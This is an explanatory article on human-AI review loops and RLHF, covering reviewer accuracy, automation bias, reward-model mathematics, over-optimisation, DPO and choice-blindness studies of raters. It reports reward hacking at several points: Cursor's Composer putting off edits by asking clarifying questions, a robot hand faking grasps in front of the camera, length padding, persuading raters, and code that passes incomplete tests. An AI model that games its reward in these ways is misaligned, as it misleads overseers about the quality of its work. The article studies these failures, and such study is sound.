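# Human-AI collaborative improvement: AI proposals, human review, and RLHF as a feedback loop

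## How a cycle of AI proposals and human review works

Human-AI collaborative improvement works through a repeated four-step cycle called a review loop. First, an AI system proposes something, such as an answer to a question, a change to a program or a plan for an experiment. Second, a human reviewer, meaning whoever has authority over the proposal, accepts or rejects it. Third, an accepted proposal takes effect: the answer is sent, the code is added to the program, or the experiment is run. Fourth, the result affects what the system proposes next, either because developers train the system on the reviewers' verdicts or because the system builds on the work they accepted.

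The code editor Cursor runs a small, very fast loop of this kind. As a programmer types, a model named Tab predicts the next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, explains how the company trains the model on programmers' reactions using reinforcement learning (RL), in which each action receives a numerical reward and training makes high-reward actions more common. In a simplified version of Cursor's scheme, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the programmer accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. A model that maximises reward will make a suggestion only when it estimates the chance of acceptance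 to be above 25%. Cursor then gives users the adjusted model and collects their reactions to it, a round that takes an hour and a half to two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures measure acceptance, which Cursor trained for, and not the quality of the accepted code.

Without the fourth step, the arrangement is an ordinary tool. A spell checker with a fixed dictionary also proposes corrections and waits for approval, but it keeps flagging the same surname however often the user rejects the correction, and a wrongly accepted correction affects only one document. In a review loop, a wrongly accepted proposal can also affect later systems. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes a common practice in which people check labels that an AI system has suggested for a data set.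 Developers then train later systems on that data, including its errors.

Without people, the cycle becomes recursive self-improvement, which the *Technical primer* from the AI Security Institute, a British government body, defines as fully automated AI research that needs no human intervention (November 2026). Current practice is only partly automated. AI agents (systems that carry out many steps on their own) write code and run experiments at AI companies, and in some projects they propose and test ideas, but people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gave similar examples a year earlier, in which people chose which algorithms from Google's AlphaEvolve to use and validated the chip designs from Google's AlphaChip. Some researchers want to keep people involved, including Weston and Foerster (2025) in *AI & Human Co-Improvement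 for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. The boundary between human review and full automation is blurry, because a laboratory whose staff approve everything after a glance still nominally follows all four steps.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the best-known way of training AI models on people's judgements, contains two such loops. People judge individual answers during training, and the developer judges the finished model before release.

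The release loop exists outside RLHF too. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month for its code suggestions, and every new model has to pass offline tests, use by GitHub's own staff and trials with users. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, make a similar distinction for human oversight in general. A radiologist who corrects one AI-written report is doing a different job from a designer who watches the system's results over weeks and decides to retrain it. Some faults are visible only to the designer, since a single decision rarely reveals that a system treats one group worse than another.

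### Four questions about any review loop

How much the human step achieves depends on details that the phrase "human in the loop" leaves out. Four questions bring them out:

1. What exactly does the reviewer see?
2. How much time and expertise does the reviewer have?
3. Can the reviewer refuse?
4. What does the system learn from the verdict?

Reviewers often see only a stand-in for the work they approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how AI agents produce plans, commands and intermediate results faster than anyone supervising them can read. Experienced software developers cope by treating the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and by assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. The code they approve may therefore contain something that neither the plan nor the test results revealed.

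Beck and colleagues showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure labeled as coming from an AI. The researchers had prepared the figures by hand and planted errors in some of them. Reviewers caught 82% of the mistyped numbers and about 77% of those from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for a valid figure, although those rules appeared at the bottom of every screen. One figure was correct, but recognizing this required knowing two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity, and only 21% of reviewers handled it correctly. Offering a bonus to the most accurate 10% made no clear difference. The workers had only a few screens of instruction, and specialists would presumably do better on the rules. Still, the result suggests that effort cannot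 replace knowledge, and that a single catch rate for human review hides large differences between kinds of error.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists a reviewer's power to change the outcome as one of four conditions for effective oversight, along with sufficient knowledge, self-control and the intention to do the job properly. It also warns of options that exist only in appearance, such as a stop button that does not work. Much smaller obstacles also affect reviewers' decisions. Beck and colleagues required some of their reviewers, chosen at random, to type in the right number whenever they rejected a figure. Those reviewers rejected fewer figures overall. They let more errors through but also threw out fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not suffer (68%, against 66% for the rest). Output targets at work plausibly push reviewers towards acceptance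 on a larger scale, and Mitchell and colleagues would drop them for anyone whose job is to scrutinise.

Training a model on users' reactions can teach it behavior that users didn't want. Cursor trains Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks, on such reactions and ships a new version as often as every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that part of the reward depended on the edits the model made. Composer could not be penalized for code it did not write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured score without doing better at what the score is meant to measure. The engineers noticed the pattern through monitoring and changed the reward. They argue that real users are harder to cheat than a simulated test,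 because people who want their work done will object. That is probably true of cheating that annoys people, but a clarifying question can look reasonable to the user who receives it. The falling rate of edits showed up in figures collected across many users.

### False approval and wrongful rejection

Reviewers can mistakenly accept a faulty proposal (a false approval) or turn away a sound one (a wrongful rejection). Beck and colleagues call these errors undercorrection and overcorrection. As an invented example, suppose an AI system makes 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are faulty, and the reviewers approve 95% of the sound ones and stop 80% of the faulty ones. Then 20 faulty proposals get through, making up 2.3% of all approvals, compared with 10% if there were no review.

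If the number of proposals grows tenfold while the staff stays the same, each proposal gets a tenth of the attention, and the catch rate might drop to, say, 40%.

| Invented example | Original volume | Ten times the volume |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Faulty proposals | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share of faulty proposals stopped | 80% | 40% |
| Sound proposals approved | 855 | 8,550 |
| Wrongful rejections | 45 | 450 |
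| False approvals | 20 | 600 |
| Faulty share of all approvals | 2.3% | 6.6% |
| Approval rate | 87.5% | 91.5% |

False approvals have risen thirtyfold, to 600, while the volume of proposals has risen tenfold. At the old catch rate there would have been 200 false approvals, and the other 400 are due to hurried reading. The approval rate has also gone up. A manager who watches only that rate will conclude that the AI system has improved, when the only change is that reviewers are reading its work less closely.

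A better system could make up for weaker review. With a catch rate of 40%, the faulty share of approvals returns to 2.3% if only about 3.6% of proposals are faulty. But outside an invented example, nobody knows how many proposals are faulty, so nobody knows the catch rate either. Mitchell and colleagues suggest estimating it by planting known errors among the proposals and counting how many the reviewers find.

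Hiring ten times as many reviewers would also restore the catch rate, but the cost may defeat the purpose. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that it is incoherent to expect both the full savings from automating analytical work and the full safety of human judgement over that work, because real review takes the time and expertise that automation was supposed to free. This argument is strongest where checking an analysis means redoing it, and weaker where a proposal takes much less work to check than to make, as when a new program's speed can be tested against the old one's.

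Most organisations will end up rationing reviewers' attention. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three options. People can approve each decision, which gives the strongest control but is the slowest option and turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. They can monitor the system and step in on exceptions, which works only if they stay alert. Or they can set goals and review overall results, which works at any volume but reveals harm to individuals late. The book recommends combining these options according to the stakes and keeping case-by-case approval for decisions that involve large sums or vulnerable people.

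### Weak reviewers and too much trust in review

A review loop can fail because reviewers have too little time, knowledge or attention, or because they lean towards the machine's answer. It can also fail because the people who set it up rely on it too heavily, either by taking approval as proof of quality or by leaving human judgement as the only check. More time and training help with the reviewers' limits, but they do little for an organisation that has no other way to catch the faulty proposals that good reviewers miss.

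The best-studied bias among reviewers is automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine's suggestion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, cites early signs that relying on AI tools encourages it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, describes a strict measure that counts only the cases where a person judged correctly at first and then accepted a wrong suggestion. This excludes errors the person would have made without the AI. The same paper finds the evidence on time pressure mixed, so the fall from 80% to 40% in the invented example is an assumption, and the true drop would depend on the task.

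Researchers disagree about how common automation bias is among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did work that resembled their own. This is a good reason not to read too much into crowdworker experiments, including the one by Beck and colleagues. However, Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experts did over-rely on AI, especially just outside their own field, as when an experienced programmer used an agent to write in an unfamiliar language. Attitude also matters, since people sceptical of AI caught more of the errors in the emissions experiment than people who liked it.

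People's skills may also fade as they use automation. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less ready the operator is when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues expect the same for people who supervise AI agents. They also expect approval fatigue, in which users who face repeated permission requests stop paying attention to what they permit. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while the work is under way. That difference is real, but some of the evidence for lasting decline among supervisors of AI agents is self-reported, and the size of the effect remains uncertain.

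Organisations can trust review too much, and this is harder to see from inside because everything appears to be in order. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that still look like control but provide less and less of it. It proposes minimum budgets for review, access to the primary evidence, and failure thresholds, fixed in advance, that stop or reverse a release. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that people need not inspect every action, because automated checks and limits on what a system may do without further permission can keep the remaining decisions few enough for people to assess.

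Excessive trust does the most damage when developers train on approvals, because training then rewards proposals that exploit reviewers' weaknesses. Tired reviewers accept fluent explanations and confident summaries. If developers count those approvals as successes, Mitchell and colleagues argue, training will favour proposals that are easy to approve, which will make reviewers less careful. They present this as a possible feedback loop and have not measured one in operation. They accept training on approvals only if developers audit the approvals against some independent measure of review quality.

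## RLHF, from a simulated backflip to InstructGPT

RLHF trains a model on people's comparisons of its outputs. In 2017, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind used simulated robots and video games to show that this could work for complex tasks. In 2022, OpenAI described applying the method to GPT-3, its 2020 large language model. The models in both experiments were far weaker than those of 2026, but later training methods still use the same mathematics and share some of the same faults.

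### The backflip and the robot hand

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a formula that scores what the system does. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg, where the formula would have to turn sensor readings into a score for how well the egg was scrambled. People can often recognise success without being able to define it, so the researchers asked people to compare pairs of attempts and used their answers to train a second model to do the scoring.

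Their best-known demonstration taught a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper to do backflips. A person watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and marked one as better, declared a tie or chose "can't tell". After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, Hopper could repeatedly flip and land upright. During that time it had accumulated about 70 hours of simulated practice, according to OpenAI's blog post *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for backflips by hand, but it produced a less elegant flip.

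The researchers judged the backflip clips themselves, but for most of the other tasks they hired contractors, who typically took three to five seconds per comparison. On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons did nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward function. Results on seven Atari video games were mixed. In the racing game Enduro, an agent that drives at random rarely passes another car, so it can learn little from the game's score. The contractors rewarded any progress towards passing, and the agent did better with their feedback than the same algorithm did with the score. In Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never learned to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to follow.

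The blog post also describes a failure in training a robot hand to grasp a ball. Evaluators judged its attempts on video, and the robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp from that angle. Evaluators mistakenly approved these attempts, and because their approval was the training signal, the robot used the trick more often. The researchers addressed this by drawing thick white lines in the scene so that evaluators could judge depth.

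### From comparisons to a reward model

The method repeats a cycle of five steps:

1. The policy (the model in training) produces several outputs for the same task.
2. Raters compare them.
3. Developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, so that it predicts which output people would prefer.
4. They train the policy to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.
5. The changed policy produces new outputs for raters to compare.

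The first four steps already yield a better policy, so the fifth is easy to skip. Christiano and colleagues tested collecting all the comparisons at the start of training, using simulated raters. In the table-tennis game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. Its reward model had been trained only on the clumsy play of an early policy and had captured only part of what makes a good game.

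To fit the reward model, the researchers used a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The reward model gives each output a number, r. The probability that a rater prefers output 1 to output 2 is then

σ(r1 − r2), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Only the gap between the two numbers matters. A gap of 0 means raters split evenly, a gap of 1 means 73% of them prefer the higher-scoring output, and a gap of 3 means 95% do. Similarly, the difference between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

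The reward model starts with arbitrary scores. Training adjusts it to reduce a loss, which for each comparison is

−log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected).

The loss is 0.31 if the reward model scores the rater's choice 1 point above the other answer, and 1.31 if it scores that choice 1 point below. Suppose 100 raters compare answers A and B, and 73 choose A. The average loss is 0.69 if the reward model scores A and B equally, 0.58 if it puts A ahead by 1, and 0.86 if it puts A ahead by 3, because a large gap greatly increases the loss on the 27 votes for B. Training therefore settles on a gap of about 1, which reflects how divided the raters were as well as which answer most of them preferred.

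In practice, a pair of outputs often gets only one vote and seldom gets 100, so the reward model has to use raters' choices on similar pairs to estimate how they would split. Some of those choices are mistakes, so Christiano and colleagues assumed that raters answer at random 10% of the time, even when one clip is obviously better.

### InstructGPT

Carrying the method over to general-purpose language models took several years. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied it to a version of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor. With 5,000 comparisons, the model learned to continue a story in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. With 60,000, it learned to summarise by copying whole sentences from the source. Raters preferred these summaries to ones written by people, perhaps because copied sentences are accurate and some raters used copying as a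 quick check for accuracy. The researchers had not told raters to penalise copying. Researchers and raters picked the same summary as the best of four 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues worked more closely with their raters. They gave the raters detailed instructions and regular feedback, and answered their questions in a chat room. Raters agreed with researchers about which of two summaries was better 77% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Researchers agreed with each other slightly less often.

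InstructGPT extended this to almost anything a customer might type. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next words of internet text, a different skill from doing what someone asks. Given a request in French for a short story about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more story requests. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. They chose them partly by a screening test on sensitive content. They trained the model in three stages, each with its own set of prompts (the text a user types in).

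| Stage | What the contractors supplied | Training prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Model answers for GPT-3 to copy | About 13,000 |
| Reward model | Rankings of four to nine answers per prompt | About 33,000 |
| Policy training | Nothing (the reward model scored the answers) | About 31,000 |

Ranking is an efficient way to collect comparisons, since ranking nine answers gives 36 pairs. The reward model was a language model with its last layer replaced so that it output a single score instead of predicting the next word.

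The contractors agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group, whose judgements played no part in training, agreed on 77.3%. So for roughly one pair in four, the result depended on who judged it, and most comparisons had only one judge, to save money. A single rater's choices can be unstable too. To test whether the reward model had learned only the tastes of particular people, Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of it on comparisons from four-fifths of the contractors and tested them on the rest. These versions predicted the training contractors' choices 72.4% of the time and the other contractors' choices 69.6% of the time. The small drop suggests that the reward model had mostly learned preferences the contractors shared.

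In the main result, contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, also called weights) to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 got a carefully written prompt with examples. The extra training took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. The test prompts came from people already using early InstructGPT models, which may have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results barely changed on prompts written for GPT-3. The second group of contractors preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first.

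The model people prefer is not always the more accurate one. In tasks such as summarising, where answers should use only the source, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But the small InstructGPT model that people had preferred to the much larger GPT-3 did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of its own size on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

OpenAI had told the contractors who rated InstructGPT's answers to reward humility, and the researchers suspect that this is why the model hedged so much. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. The contractors were also told to put helpfulness first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The raters were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast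 Asia, OpenAI's researchers wrote the raters' instructions, and OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge this openly and don't claim that any of these groups is the right source of preferences.

### How a modest lean becomes nearly fixed behavior

A policy that chased the reward model's score without limit could drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty and train the policy to maximise

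expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. It is the average, over the policy's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model. It is 0 if nothing has changed. The number β sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving. Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty because it discourages the policy from always giving the same kind of answer and keeps the answers close to those that the reward model has learned to judge.

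The penalty does the first job less well than one might expect. Suppose 73% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, which makes the reward gap 1, and set A's reward to 1 and B's to 0. The starting model gives the two answers equally often, and β is 0.5. A policy that keeps those odds has an expected reward of 0.5 and incurs no penalty. A policy that always gives A has a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.347, for a net of 0.653. The policy with the highest net reward gives A 88% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.881 and its penalty is 0.164, for a net of 0.717.

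The general solution appears in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a paper on a simpler way to train on comparisons. The ideal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

(its probability under the starting model) × e^(reward/β).

With two answers that start out equal and a reward gap of 1, the odds in favour of A are therefore e^(1/β) to 1.

| β | Odds of A against B | How often the ideal policy gives A |
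|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 to 1 | Over 99.99% |

The policy reproduces the raters' own split only at β = 1. Developers usually choose a value between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). InstructGPT used 0.02. At these low values, a modest preference among raters becomes nearly fixed behavior. The table overstates the effect because real training stops short of the ideal policy, but the direction is right. When Slocum and colleagues asked a model trained on human comparisons for two-sentence stories about a doctor, it kept giving her the same name.

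Whether this is a fault depends on why the raters disagreed. If 27% of them picked B by mistake, always giving A is the right response, just as a majority vote is usually more reliable than a single juror. Raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in one widely used data set, and researchers attribute much of that to random error. But raters can also disagree because they hold different views, and a 73% preference for A affects the reward model the same way in either case. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on how best to reduce income inequality, in which 55% favour a higher minimum wage and the rest divide among education, a basic income and lower taxes on the rich. A model that nearly always recommends the minimum wage misrepresents what people think.

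To fix this, they propose splitting the KL penalty into two terms with separate weights, one to keep answers varied and one to keep them likely under the starting model. With the first weight at 1, the policy can match the raters' split, though the starting model's probabilities still influence the result. In their experiments, intermediate settings worked best, because quality began to fall when they pushed for full variety.

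Those leanings can override the raters' preferences. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) examines cases where the starting model gives one answer 99% of the time. If 73% of raters prefer the rare answer, then under the formula the policy still gives it less than 3% of the time at β = 1, but more than 99% of the time at β = 0.1. So no single β reproduces the raters' split on every question.

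### What raters see and what changes

RLHF has the four steps of a review loop, but the third is unusual. The model proposes answers and raters judge them. In a code review, the approved code would then take effect. In RLHF, the raters' choices are instead used to change the policy's weights, and the changed policy writes the next answers. No person inspects that change, and inspecting it would do little good because it consists of small adjustments to billions of numbers.

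RLHF uses raters' judgements to train a reward model, which then guides the policy's training by scoring outputs the raters never saw. For InstructGPT, raters ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts, and policy training then used 256,000 new answers that only the reward model scored. In the 2017 experiments, people saw less than 1% of what the agents did. The method is affordable because it needs so little human feedback. Christiano and colleagues estimated that it cut the human effort roughly a thousandfold, to the point where 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage.

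The extension can work surprisingly well. Over 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, yet the model often followed instructions in other languages, and it wrote the French story about the frog. But a reward model can extend bad judgements just as readily. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single field, medicine or finance, with the harmful answer marked as better. The reward models then also preferred harmful answers to general questions. They did not develop this preference when both answers in the medical pairs were sound and the politer one was marked as better. Ordinary language models trained on the same harmful pairs shifted much less. The researchers mislabelled the pairs deliberately, and real raters' mistakes would be more scattered. Still, a consistent error in one small part of the data could affect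 scores far outside it.

Training can also change behavior that no rater was asked about. The first versions of InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including answering questions about a passage and translating from French. The raters' comparisons would not have revealed this, but Ouyang and colleagues found it by running the tests separately. They repaired most of the damage by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text back in, which worked better than raising the KL penalty. People can judge a changed model only by its behavior, so developers have to look for faults like these when they review the model before release.

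Raters also have limited power to reject both answers, since someone who thinks both are bad can still only say which is worse. InstructGPT's raters did score each answer from 1 to 7 and tick boxes for faults such as harmful advice, but the reward model learned only from the rankings. Its loss depends only on the difference between the rewards it assigns to two answers, so a pair of terrible answers can teach it the same thing as a pair of excellent ones. The researchers dropped ties from the data. In 2017 they had counted a tie as half a vote for each clip and dropped a pair when the rater chose "can't tell."

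### Over-optimisation

The reward model only estimates what raters would say, and training searches for answers that it scores highly. Some of those answers are good, but others score highly because the estimate is wrong, and a longer search finds more of these. This is over-optimisation, a form of reward hacking in which the measured reward keeps rising while true quality peaks and then falls.

Stiennon and colleagues observed it with human judges. They trained several policies against one reward model, varying the strength of the KL penalty, and asked raters to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light training improved the summaries. Further training made them worse, even though the reward model predicted that raters would like them more. Eventually, its scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences.

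Tracing the whole curve this way would take a huge number of human ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a simulation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated the scores from a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the true, or "gold", reward, and had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers in place of human raters. They then trained smaller reward models on these labels, trained policies against the smaller models, and scored the policies' answers with the gold reward model.

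The measured reward went up throughout. The gold reward rose, levelled off and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold reward after reinforcement learning closely followed

d × (a − b × log d),

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. At first a dominates and moving away from the starting model pays off. As d grows, the second term catches up. The curve peaks where log d = a/b − 1, and at about 2.7 times that distance the formula puts the policy back where it started, with all the gains gone. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their peak came later and was higher. More comparisons helped as well, but with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models did little better than chance.

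A bias toward length can cause this fall. Suppose the longer answer in the raters' comparisons is usually better because it contains more information. The reward model learns to score longer answers higher. Training then produces answers longer than any the raters saw, and their scores keep rising even though the extra length is padding. Gao and colleagues had seen policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better. Stiennon and colleagues' reward model had a similar bias. When someone improved a summary by shortening it, human judges preferred the new version 76% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher 63% of the time.

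In the simulation, the KL penalty, which is meant to prevent over-optimisation, only made the policy stop sooner. At any distance from the starting model, policies trained with and without the penalty had the same gold reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, choosing β amounts to choosing a stopping point, and developers have to consult people again to find the right one because the measured reward shows no peak.

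Fresh comparisons help for the same reason. Each new round trains the reward model on the policy's current behaviour, including any new ways of exploiting the reward model. In 71% of comparisons in the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, raters preferred a summarising model trained with continuing feedback to one trained only on comparisons from the original model. Continuing feedback made no difference on the simpler style tasks. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting the same amount of training into k rounds, each with a new reward model, should raise the final gold reward in proportion to log k. They hadn't tested this, and the calculation assumes that the constants stay the same from round to round.

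The simulation probably understates the problem. Its gold reward model gives labels that are correct by definition, while human raters get tired and can approve the wrong thing, as they did with the robot hand. A policy may also learn to persuade raters instead of being right. A reward model that predicted such raters perfectly would reward the same mistakes.

### Human comparisons in 2025 and 2026

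InstructGPT's recipe is no longer the only way to use human comparisons. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on them without a separate reward model. It relies on the formula for the ideal policy, which also works in reverse. If the ideal policy follows from the rewards, one can read the reward gap between two answers off the policy, as

β × [log(policy's probability of A / starting probability of A) − log(policy's probability of B / starting probability of B)].

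In the example with β = 0.5, the policy started at 50% each for A and B and ended at 88% for A and 12% for B. The expression then comes to 1, the original gap. DPO replaces r_preferred − r_rejected in the reward model's loss with this expression and adjusts the policy directly. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) notes that DPO needs the same human data as RLHF but no reinforcement learning.

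This makes training much simpler, but it doesn't improve the review. The raters see the same pairs of answers and still don't see the change to the weights. The ideal policy is also the same, so training amplifies a modest preference in the same way. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites work in which quality also rose and then fell under methods of this kind, even though they have no separate reward model.

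In a larger change, much of the reward now comes from automatic checks. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run code against its tests. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, says the main drawback of DPO is that it can learn only from preferences, whereas the kind of reinforcement learning used for InstructGPT works with any reward. Unlike human ratings, automatic checks aren't affected by fatigue or fluent prose, but a policy can still exploit gaps in them, for instance by writing incorrect code that passes incomplete tests.

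Checked rewards can narrow a model's range too. The usual check gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no preference between correct answers. In theory, the policy should drop the wrong answers and keep the correct ones in their original proportions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a real model often can't represent that ideal exactly. With a small β, training pushes it towards repeating a few correct answers, which is easier to reach and scores almost as well. Some of the sameness that people associate with RLHF may therefore come from a small β, regardless of the reward's source.

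Human comparisons still provide a signal for work that no program can score, such as whether an explanation is clear or a reply is tactful. Such work was most of what OpenAI's customers wanted in 2022. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of the prompts in InstructGPT's data, and classification and question answering about 18%. Code was a tiny share but has grown enormously since, so there is now more work that tests can check. AI models also do some of the comparing in place of human raters. But even in programming, tests can show that code runs correctly, not that it is the change the user wanted, so Cursor still trains on what its users accept and reject.

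## An experiment in which raters did not notice that their choices had been swapped

RLHF assumes that a rater who picks one answer over another prefers it, at least slightly. If the picks were largely arbitrary, the reward model would learn from noise. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested how firmly raters hold their choices by secretly swapping some of them.

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each saw 20 pairs of AI answers and picked the better one in each pair. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, a public data set that Anthropic built in 2022 to train a helpful and harmless assistant. For half of the pairs, participants then saw a new page that presented a single answer as the one they had selected and asked for their reasons. On four of those ten pages, the answer shown was the one they had rejected.

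Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Thirty-nine of the 50 participants never objected. One pair of answers concerned why people call Lucifer the morning star. The participant chose an answer that explained the link with Venus, which shines like a star in the morning sky. The next page instead showed the other answer, which confused Lucifer with the planet. The participant praised it for "specific and accurate information" and cited its claim about how bright the object is.

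Psychologists call this choice blindness. In the original 2005 experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and an experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. They reported only 13% of the swaps, and often explained why they had chosen a face they had in fact turned down.

### What an unnoticed swap can show

The 91% figure makes the participants look more suggestible than they were. Wu used AI models to sort the written reasons by the answer they matched. Only 42 of the 200 matched the swapped answer, as in the Lucifer case. Another 69 matched the answer the participant had originally chosen, although it was no longer on the screen. One person praised the extra detail about what Columbus wanted to do, which only the original choice contained. Most of the rest, such as "Good response. I like it", were too vague to match to either answer.

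Some participants probably noticed and kept quiet. Nine people who had never objected described the swaps in a questionnaire afterwards. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 64 people who chose between photographs or between faces. When later asked to pick out the swapped pairs, they identified 135 (66%) of the 206 swaps they had not clearly reported at the time. Their pupils had also widened at such swaps, a sign of surprise. Many had assumed that they had pressed the wrong key or that the swaps were part of the experiment. Participants identified 83% of these unreported swaps for colour photographs but only 29% for black-and-white faces, which are harder to remember, so some people do miss swaps when the options are forgettable.

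Wu argues that noticing a swap makes no difference to RLHF if the rater says nothing, because the label is still corrupted. But Wu made the swap after the participant had chosen. Ordinary RLHF has no such step, so the label would have recorded the original choice. The experiment tests how well people remember and defend a choice, and its design made both difficult. The page showed only one answer, whereas professional raters often see both throughout. Fifty crowdworkers are also a small sample, and trained raters may behave differently.

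People can forget a choice that was sensible when they made it, so a better test of whether it was arbitrary is to ask the same question again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of personalised AI answers, includes a small test of this kind, in which ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time overall, 74% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". Someone who picks their favoured answer 80% of the time on each occasion would match their own earlier choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but these choices look noisy rather than arbitrary.

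### Why raters disagree

Wu's participants agreed with the existing HH-RLHF labels 56% of the time, barely better than guessing. When Anthropic built the data set, its researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63% of the time, which *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) calls poor. Anthropic had selected workers mainly for the quality of their conversations with the AI and had not checked how well their choices agreed with anyone else's. Experts who compared long research reports for *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) agreed 71% of the time, close to the figure for InstructGPT's contractors.

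These percentages make individual raters look worse than they are. If two people each independently pick the better answer 75% of the time, they will agree on only 62.5% of pairs.

Often, though, neither answer is better for everyone. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two data sets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Raters disagreed on 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other. The researchers read a sample of these disagreements and found that errors in the answers contributed to 14% and 24% of them in the two data sets, and length to 38% and 44%. For example, when a user asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, one answer was 356 words long and the other 53, and raters differed over how much detail they wanted. In about a fifth of the disagreements, the request was unclear.

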